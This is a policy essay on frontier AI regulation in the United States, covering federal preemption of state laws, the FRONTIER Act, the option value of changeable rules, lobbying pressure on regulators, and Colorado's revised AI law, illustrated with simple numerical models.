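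OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and resources for testing the most advanced AI systems. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, for example, may require classified knowledge. OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism," which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes as writing the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. OpenAI argues that building on the broadly similar laws that large and influential states have already passed should make it easier to establish a single national system.

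In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the act the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it leaves technical standards out of the law and has licensed verifiers judge each developer's plan, so Congress would not have to pass a new law whenever testing methods improved.

Two days after Cantwell published her principles, the libertarian Cato Institute responded with Londono (2026), *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*. The paper argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it preempts state law, and it calls the patchwork of state rules for earlier digital technologies "costly, confusing, and self-defeating."

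The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI rules, because frontier companies can afford to comply with three similar state laws. Obernolte had worried about two people starting a company in a garage, but few startups that small have spent $1 billion on AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praising the act for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models."

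The federal duties would also add less than they seem to. A developer that sells its models nationwide is already subject to the frontier laws of California and New York, and Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* notes that Illinois has enacted the first mandatory yearly outside audits. The FRONTIER Act's main additions are the emergency orders and the verifiers who judge whether a safety plan is adequate. Those are important powers, but Congress could create them without limiting the states.

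### Certain limits and uncertain duties

Safety groups objected to preemption as soon as the June draft appeared. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current state rules into a federal ceiling while the technology was changing fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much.

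These critics mostly object to the terms of the trade. Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft and pass it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would accept preemption if it was narrow and depended on strong federal duties. The FRONTIER Act partly meets these conditions by narrowing preemption, but it also loosens the restrictions on preemption by dropping the three-year limit.

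Another problem is that the FRONTIER Act would limit the states from the day it became law, but some duties on developers would start later. The emergency powers and the safety reports on new models would start immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one with room for a client. If licensing took a year, that duty would begin two years after the limits on the states, and if the under secretary never licensed anyone, it would never begin. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules, but the Commerce Department has already missed a deadline for its list of onerous state laws.

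Funding is also uncertain. The June draft authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the center that would license auditors, though Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate bill. The FRONTIER Act contains no such authorization, and its only fee from developers covers the cost of registering them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the act for creating the new under secretary in a definition and giving the office no staff.

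A developer can enforce preemption itself by asking a court to stop a state from enforcing a forbidden law. The federal safety duties depend much more on officials who want to implement and enforce them. Without asking Congress, a later administration could raise the thresholds, write undemanding requirements for safety plans or bring few cases.

The bill has one good safeguard against this. State attorneys general who sign up can sue developers that violate the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A state could therefore enforce those duties when the federal government did not. But it could not strengthen weak rules, issue an emergency order or license a verifier.

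The trade is worthwhile only if the federal government is likely enough to enforce the new duties. Suppose state safety laws prevent 10 units of harm a year, while federal duties would prevent 16 if the government enforced them and none if it didn't. If the probability of enforcement is p, replacing the state laws with a federal ceiling prevents 16p units on average, which is better than keeping the state laws only if p is above 62.5%.

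With a floor, the state laws remain as a backup. If following two sets of rules costs developers an extra 2, the average benefit is

16p + 10(1 − p) − 2 = 8 + 6p.

This is more than 16p whenever p is below 80%. So even people who are sure the federal duties are better than the state ones should prefer a floor unless they are also quite sure the government will carry out the federal duties. Congress could make the choice easier by delaying preemption on each subject until the federal duty on that subject has started.

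### After the midterms

None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker LegiScan, in *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Both parties are divided over preemption. Three House Democrats helped release the June draft, but others rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter."

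*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described September talks on a similar trade among Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The senators had not published the bill's text, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

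Cantwell had no part in Thune's negotiations, but the election has strengthened her position. She could again chair the Commerce Committee when Democrats take over the Senate in January, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) anticipated. An aide said her principles could become more than one bill and that civil or criminal penalties were still to be worked out. According to *Cantwell signals openness AI framework*, she had already met the White House's science adviser to discuss a uniform national standard, so she may be open to some limits on state law.

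Democrats will still need some Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and Trump's signature unless they can override a veto. Cruz wants any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws," so Republicans will probably ask for preemption in return for binding duties. Democrats have reason to be careful about agreeing, because Trump's appointees would be the first to enforce those duties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

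## The case for keeping AI rules easy to change

The moratorium would have kept state AI rules lax for years, and the safety bills of 2026 would write some stricter rules into federal law. Some people in AI policy think it is too early to commit to either kind. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in a few years, so they want governments to keep their rules easy to change while they learn more. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with more knowledge, option value.

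### Too early to know, too late to control

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980 what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

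*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Once a technology is that widespread, the companies and customers who depend on it will resist new rules.

The article also finds that governments have coped better than the dilemma suggests. Many new technologies caused familiar harms, such as smoke, so regulators knew what to look for. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to understand, but few organizations ran them and almost everyone agreed that they needed strict precautions. These two cases are evidence against waiting, because strict rules worked even though regulators knew fairly little. Frontier AI also has few developers, but there is much less agreement about how dangerous it is. The article puts AI among the hardest technologies to control, because the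 term covers so many different things that a rule for "AI" can easily cover too much or too little.

Collingridge also advised societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, advice that Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. AI data centers have all four. An AI model is more flexible, at least while its developer runs it on its own servers and can alter or withdraw it. A government that attracts data centers by promising stable rules may therefore be creating investments that make the rules hard to change later.

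### What the option is worth

A small example shows how much the ability to change course can matter. Suppose a government is choosing AI rules for two periods. Lax rules bring society a benefit of 10 in each period, and strict rules bring 4. There is a 20% chance that the technology will prove dangerous, in which case lax rules will yield −100 in the second period. The government finds out just before the second period begins. Its choices are worth, on average:

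- Fixed lax rules: 10 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = −2
- Fixed strict rules: 4 + 4 = 8
- Changeable rules that start lax: 10 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 4) = 18.8

The option to change is worth 10.8 here, the difference between changeable rules and the better of the two fixed ones.

If the chance of danger is only 2%, fixed lax rules are worth 17.8 and changeable ones 19.88, so the option to change them is worth 2.08. Investors may put in less money if they fear that the rules will change. If society loses more than 2.08 as a result, about a tenth of what the technology is worth, the government should promise to keep the rules lax. At a 20% chance of danger, investors' fear would have to reduce the technology's value by more than half before any fixed rule was better.

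Changeable rules beat fixed lax ones by 104 times the probability of danger, because in the dangerous case society gets 4 instead of −100. If that probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss from promising lax rules is almost nothing, but if it is 10%, the loss is greater than a whole period's benefits. Much of the disagreement about commitments to lax AI rules is probably about this number.

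The example favors changeable rules, though, by assuming that the government always tightens them in time. If it does so only with probability s, and the chance of danger is 20%, changeable rules are worth −2 + 20.8s. That is less than the 8 from strict rules fixed at the start if s is below about 48%. So a person who doubts that Congress can act quickly has a reason to want strict rules now, even if they turn out to be unnecessary.

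### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The example also assumes that the government will learn whether the technology is dangerous. Two economic models of AI differ on how fast society should adopt it, largely because they make different assumptions about where that knowledge comes from.

In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, knowledge comes with time. An economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A school system, for instance, might find it impossible to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students. A sector should switch when

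gain today > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss is the present value of what society would lose if the sector were stuck.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the new technology will cause one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors should therefore switch to the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

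If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. The result holds when a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. If the damages are smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

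Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of knowledge "lab learning" and doubts that it is enough. In his model, society discovers a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, d the damage per period if the technology is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can stop using the technology, adopting it everywhere at once is worth

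b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The last term is the second-period benefit, which society receives only if the first period revealed no harm. If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, adoption without learning is worthwhile only when μ is below 25%. With learning, it is worthwhile for μ up to about 39%, because what society learns in the first period can justify an expected loss in that period.

Gans reaches a more cautious result when adoption is irreversible. A government inclined to go ahead should then slow down, while one inclined to refuse may still want to try the technology on a small scale.

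The table uses the earlier two-period example, with its 20% chance of danger, to show how the two assumptions interact. The government either starts with lax rules, which let everyone adopt the technology, or starts with strict rules and loosens them if it learns that the technology is safe.

| Can society undo early adoption? | How does the government learn? | Start lax | Start strict |
|---|---|---|---|
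| Yes | By testing | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| Yes | Only through use | 18.8 | 8 |
| No | By testing | −2 | 12.8 |
| No | Only through use | −2 | 8 |

In the last row, a limited trial could do better than either choice. If the government allowed a tenth of all uses, and this was enough to reveal any danger, the result would be 11.3 even if the government could never undo that tenth.

AI probably belongs in several of these rows. Developers can test whether a model is good at breaking into computers before they release it, but Gans points out that tests work less well for harms that depend on how people respond. A chatbot may make homework pointless but also give students a private tutor, and laboratory tests cannot show which effect will be larger. If schools also find it hard to stop using chatbots, as Acemoglu and Lensman fear, a trial in a few schools would be better than a ban or a rushed rollout.

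Some of the most serious risks belong in the third row, where testing is possible but mistakes are permanent. For example, if someone steals a dangerous model, no later rule can get it back. For such risks, starting with lax rules gives up the option to change course, and strict rules that the government can loosen preserve it better.

Neither model fits real AI policy closely. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the values of their main parameters, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Actual adoption has also been far faster than their slow schedule, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users two months after its launch. Gans assumes a single decision-maker, but notes that countries can learn from each other's experiments, so each has too little reason to run its own. The same is presumably true of American states.

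Both papers support rules that change as evidence comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman would generally begin with restrictions, especially where the possible harm is greatest, and relax them later. Gans would often begin with wide use and restrict it if harm appeared. A ten-year freeze would prevent Gans's approach, and strict rules that nobody could relax would prevent Acemoglu and Lensman's.

### Rules aimed at a moving target

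AI laws have to define which systems they cover, and several of these definitions have become outdated. *A Moving Target* (Leicht, 2025) describes how this happened to the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters began with rules for AI systems in particular uses. When powerful general-purpose models arrived, the drafters added duties for those models, identifying them by the amount of computing used in training. Developers soon began to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering, so the amount of training became a poorer guide to what a model could do.

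California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would still have covered the most expensive American models, but it would have missed some cheaper ones that were nearly as capable. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have updated a regulation much faster.

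Just after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, Leicht admitted that he could not say what a comprehensive AI law should contain. He also opposed the moratorium, because a government might need to act urgently at any time. He favored modest steps that would be useful however the technology developed, such as making companies disclose their safety practices.

He did not think governments could wait for harm to appear in the statistics. A new training method might make models far more capable almost overnight, and by the time economic data reflected this, it could be too late. He also had doubts about laws that take effect only when AI passes some test, partly because developers could manipulate the test.

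### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, call this strategy "radical optionality." Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely so they can regulate well later. They would collect safety reports from developers, protect employees who warn them of dangers, hire technical experts, test models themselves, and help companies guard their models against theft.

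Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They think governments should pay for such measures even if there is a 95% chance the money will be wasted, because AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But if the stakes are that high, a 5% chance of preventing a disaster might also justify expensive safety rules. Winter and Bullock resist that conclusion because they think early rules often fail and that slowing innovation also does serious harm.

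They also use option value to argue against the 2025 moratorium. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have lifted the moratorium early or replaced the state laws with federal ones. If Congress leaves state laws alone until it has decided on a federal approach, it can still preempt them later. The moratorium's supporters replied that states grow attached to their own laws, so waiting has drawbacks too. But even if Congress finds one state's law hard to override, the other 49 states can still try something else.

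Anthropic supported this approach but later decided that it was no longer enough. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the earlier position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Anthropic therefore supported policies that would "preserve optionality," such as laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

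Amodei wanted to avoid more detailed rules partly because of Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. He found that with a rigid list of requirements, items that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing. When this happens, a company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

By 2026, he wrote, the risks were "clearly here." His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, according to Winter and Bullock, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. He now wanted independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He still opposed going further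 without evidence that it was necessary.

Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic would have to follow these rules but could afford the tests more easily than a small competitor. His account still fits the theory fairly well, because Anthropic waited, learned something, and changed its recommendation. But a company can change its recommendation quickly, and the option to change course is worth much less to a government that takes years to use it. Amodei himself thought policymakers were at least a year behind the technology, and six months after his essay Congress had not passed any of the main frontier safety proposals.

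### Would changeable rules scare off investors?

The most common objection is that companies will not invest if the rules may change. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the mere threat of wider legal liability for them. But the companies feared a stricter rule, so the figure does not show how much they would have minded not knowing whether rules would become stricter or looser.

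Earlier versions of SB 1047 let a regulator update the definition of a covered model and had no $100 million threshold. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Start-ups could plan around a fixed number, which they could not do with a regulator's future judgment, but the number also made the definition go out of date faster.

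AI companies have together committed trillions of dollars to data centers without any promise that the rules will stay the same, so the cost of uncertainty is probably modest for the largest of them. Rules can also change without surprising investors. British Telecom's investors accepted a tighter price cap because the regulator followed a procedure they understood. An AI regulator could likewise publish its evidence and give notice before changing a technical threshold.

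A promise of fixed rules may also be worth less to investors than it seems. If AI caused a disaster, voters would demand action whatever an earlier legislature had promised, and a government that had learned nothing in the meantime might respond clumsily. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) suggests that companies might prefer a government that could respond in a competent and targeted way.

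### Who would use the power to change them?

Libertarians worry that a government with more power to regulate AI will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators hammers and finding that they "hallucinate nails." They answer that elected officials should supervise the regulators, and that powers to collect information and hire experts do little harm even if misused.

They leave broad new emergency powers out of their proposal because of the risk of abuse. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. But leaving those powers out creates a gap in their strategy. In the two-period example, a government that discovers the danger gets the 18.8 only if it has the legal power to tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act's temporary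 emergency orders may be a reasonable compromise.

Lobbying is harder to deal with. If an agency can revise a rule every year, companies can press for a weaker one every year, often when few voters are paying attention. Fixing the rules does not keep lobbyists out, since they have more to gain from a law that is meant to last, but it does mean they have to win while the public is watching. White House supervision may not help much, now that presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. A president who wants to please the industry could weaken a flexible rule as quickly as another could strengthen it.

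Callander (2025) warns in *Regulating AI* that the industry may also gain influence faster than the government gains knowledge. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of proving dangerous and that, without lobbying, a government would tighten its rules in time in 90% of those cases. Changeable rules would then be worth 16.7. If lobbying cut that 90% to 40%, they would be worth only 6.3, and the public would be better off with strict rules that nobody could weaken.

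## The case for barring weaker rules

Some people favor the opposite of the 2025 moratorium because they worry about lobbying. They would adopt strict safety rules early and make them hard to weaken.

Weakening a safety rule usually benefits a few companies immediately, while the harm comes later and falls on many people. Suppose a rule change would save five AI developers $100 million a year each, but raise the expected damage from accidents by $3 billion a year, or about $9 for each American. Each developer could afford to lobby for the change for years. Hardly anyone would write to a senator over $9 a year, especially since the accidents may not happen until the senator has left office.

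A government that expects this may want to bind its successors because it worries that they will serve the companies instead of the public. This differs somewhat from the flood plain example, where the later government meant well.

### Callander's race

Callander, a political economist at Stanford, explains why the pressure may grow over time:

1. Nobody yet knows the best rules for AI. If the government knew them, it could impose them while the industry was still weak.
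2. The government learns about AI's effects mainly by watching people use it, so it learns faster when the industry grows faster.
3. Growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to block new rules.
4. By the time the government knows which rules it needs, it may no longer be able to pass them.

In Callander's account, society can reverse its adoption of AI at first, but doing so gets harder as the industry grows. Companies could help by sharing what they already know about AI's harms. But Callander cites his work with Li, which found that governments have trouble getting this information from companies that hope to profit, and more so in more competitive markets.

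A large industry isn't always powerful. According to Callander, an industry's power depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, where they live, how much the public likes it, and how much money it can spend. The AI industry has money, and even the much smaller cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. One in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to the title of a piece by the consumer group Public Citizen. The piece is cited in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. But many of those lobbyists may work for hospitals or banks rather than AI companies.

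The industry is weaker in other respects. A finished data center employs few people. In November 2026, voters backed restrictions in nearly all local and state ballot measures on data centers, after companies had committed trillions of dollars to building them. This is some evidence against Callander's prediction, but people can see and hear a data center, while few will notice if Congress weakens a testing requirement for AI models.

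Callander also expects politics to affect the technology itself. The first companies to succeed can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then have a reason to copy those methods, since the standards might exclude a company with a very different approach. If someone later invented a safer kind of AI, the established companies might be able to keep it off the market.

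### Keeping market power out of politics

One of the two remedies Callander suggests is to have an independent agency regulate AI, as many governments did with utilities. The legislature would still oversee the agency, but the industry would find it hard to get the agency's powers repealed because the Senate's filibuster lets 41 senators block most bills.

He warns that the industry may capture the agency, so that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. He would therefore prefer a new agency that deals only with AI, created before the industry is strong. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after. At a minimum, Congress could put one existing agency in charge, so companies could not shop around for the friendliest one. Congress could also decide whether lawyers, economists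 or engineers should run that agency.

The filibuster makes it hard for Congress to repeal an AI agency's powers, but it does less to ensure that the agency uses them. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably replace the agency's head with someone who leaves those powers unused, without a vote in Congress.

Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has everything it needs for political power. The government could, for example, separate the companies with the most money from the companies with many employees and a popular product. Applying rules to AI models or to the apps built on them would also affect how the industry divides. Companies with competing political interests might reveal each other's problems when they lobbied. Dividing the industry this way would be difficult now, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon already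 have both the money and the popular products, and would lobby against any attempt to split them up.

Neither remedy requires the government to choose strict rules today. The argument for choosing them now depends on how likely the government is to lose the race.

### When strict rules are worth more

In the earlier two-period example, where the chance of danger is 20%, rules that start lax but can be changed are worth 18.8 if the government can always tighten them in time.

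Losing the power to tighten them costs society 104 if AI is dangerous. If r is the probability of losing it, changeable rules are worth

18.8 − (0.2 × 104 × r) = 18.8 − 20.8r.

Strict rules that nobody can change are worth 8, so they are better once r is above about 0.52.

Whether strict rules are better depends heavily on p, the chance that AI is dangerous. Changeable rules are worth 20 − 6p − 104pr, where r is the chance that the government loses the power to tighten them. At a 50% chance of danger, strict rules are better once r is above about 17%. If the chance of danger is less than about 11%, changeable rules are better even if the government is certain to lose that power. So someone who thinks AI is probably safe can accept everything Callander says about lobbying and still oppose strict rules.

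Strict rules that nobody can change are wasteful if AI turns out to be safe. Suppose the government starts with strict rules and can loosen them after testing. If it loosens them only when AI is safe, this is worth 12.8. But lobbyists may persuade it to loosen them when AI is dangerous. If they succeed in a fraction w of the dangerous cases, the value falls to

12.8 − 20.8w.

This is less than 8 once w is above about 23%, so a complete ban on weakening the rules makes sense in this example only if the government would wrongly loosen them in at least that share of the dangerous cases. If it would make that mistake less often, the ability to correct an excessive rule is worth the risk.

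### How a weak rule can lower safety

Before protecting a rule from change, a government should also check that the rule improves safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak rule can reduce it. In their model, one company develops a general AI model, and a second company, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has four moves:

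1. The government announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the general model.
4. The specialist decides how much more safety to add.

Customers pay more for a safer product, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest case, the revenue equals the product's final safety level, and a company that adds an amount x pays x². If two companies split the revenue equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

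Suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and sets no requirement for the developer. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist has to add all 0.49 itself, which leaves it a profit of only about 0.005. The product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule.

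With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by neglecting safety. A minimum above 0.5 cannot backfire, because it exceeds the level the companies would have chosen.

A stronger rule that covers both companies can make both better off. If the government requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, each company adds 0.5. Each receives 0.5 and spends 0.25, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and the product is twice as safe.

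The companies could not easily do this without the rule. If the developer went first and added 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25. The specialist would then earn 0.3125, but the developer would earn 0.125, less than if it had never tried. The developer expects this, so it adds only 0.25. The specialist could promise to do its share, but companies can break their safety promises. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe the rule as a commitment device, and think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

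For this to work, the developer has to believe the rule will still apply when the specialist's turn comes. If the government drops the specialist's requirement after the developer has invested, the developer is left with the profit of 0.125. A developer in this position would want a strict rule that is also hard to weaken.

Laufer and colleagues also solved a version of their model in which companies invest in both safety and performance, for 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue splits. Weak rules again backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist. This may matter for preemption, because the Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would have let states regulate only the use of AI. Many state rules on ordinary harms, such as bias in a hiring tool, would then have fallen on the specialist alone.

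In the model, companies gain from stricter rules because customers pay for safety. The model does not include people who are not customers, and developers have less reason to welcome a rule that protects those people.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The same week, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models.

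In December 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) warned that Biden's executive order on AI was in danger because its supporters had failed to protect it from partisan politics. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He did not need a vote in Congress or any evidence that the order had failed.

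The order is a clear example of a safety rule that was easy to remove, but a weaker example of Callander's race. Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke it, so it ended because of an election rather than years of quiet lobbying. The AI Safety Institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's AI Act was a statute, which should have made it harder to remove than an executive order. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to write a risk management policy, assess each system's likely effects, and tell people when AI would help decide their case.

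Companies criticized the Act, and legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Polis called a special session in August 2025, but the bills to amend the Act stalled again. Days before the session closed, the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, proposed delaying the Act until June 30, 2026. Polis then brought together companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

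xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act in April 2026, while the state was still working on the replacement. The company argued that the Act violated free speech, burdened business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied people equal protection of the law (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

Axios reported that this was the first time the US Justice Department had intervened in a case against state AI rules. The department made two equal protection arguments. It argued that a company liable for unintentional differences between racial groups would have to discriminate to remove them. The Justice Department (2026) also objected to the Act's exemption for AI systems designed to increase diversity, calling it a carveout for discrimination.

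Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had doubts about the Act himself and quickly agreed to pause enforcement instead of fighting for it. A commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation counted this as the first victory for the Justice Department's AI task force. But in its *Minute Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Colorado only approved a pause that both sides had requested, and did not decide whether the Act was constitutional.

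The order also applies to any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session. The state cannot investigate violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days afterward. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its detailed rules to make that request.

Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1 and gave it final approval on May 12. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the special duty to prevent discrimination and the risk policies and assessments, and relies on existing discrimination law instead. Businesses must still tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the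 technology's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and request human review.

### Why Colorado changed its mind

The new law is clearly weaker overall, but legislators may have had good reasons to pass it. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. The new law also covers some older scoring software that the original Act may have missed. Consumer advocates took part in the negotiations, and few legislators voted against the law. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

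But the Act never took effect, so legislators could not have learned this from seeing it work. Companies could estimate its cost and complain in advance, but the people it might have protected from an unfair rejection did not know they would need it. Whatever legislators' motives, this imbalance makes new safety rules easy to weaken. European lawmakers likewise postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems before they took effect.

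Some of the strictness may return through the attorney general's rules. His office proposed detailed rules on August 11, 2026, covering what businesses must disclose and when a human review counts as "meaningful." The law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the rules would create more work than the law's text suggested. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules in October.

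The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind the office later. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties or, failing that, for the state to write its leniency into the rules.

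The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but companies cannot be sure it will last either. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt it too. And because of the court's order, Colorado may be unable to punish violations in the law's first months.

### Protecting the wrong rules

Protecting early rules from weakening could leave a country stuck with bad ones. Leicht argued in 2024 that safety campaigners had asked governments to regulate abilities that AI did not yet have. The burdens of these rules, such as extra paperwork, come immediately, while any benefits come later. The rules also bring their opponents together. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the people who had fought the bill already knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

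Leicht thought early warnings could make later ones less believable. Some officials came to expect AI-designed diseases sooner than the evidence justified, and campaigners lost credibility when studies suggested the current danger was limited. He would have put more effort into government institutes that test AI and build expertise, and left most binding rules for later.

Some of the abilities Leicht had in mind have since arrived, particularly in hacking, so the complaint about regulating imaginary technology is weaker now than it was in 2024. A more general reply is that waiting for clear evidence is a poor plan if the first clear evidence is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody could learn from the mistake afterwards. Leicht accepts that his argument is less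 persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first as a warning.

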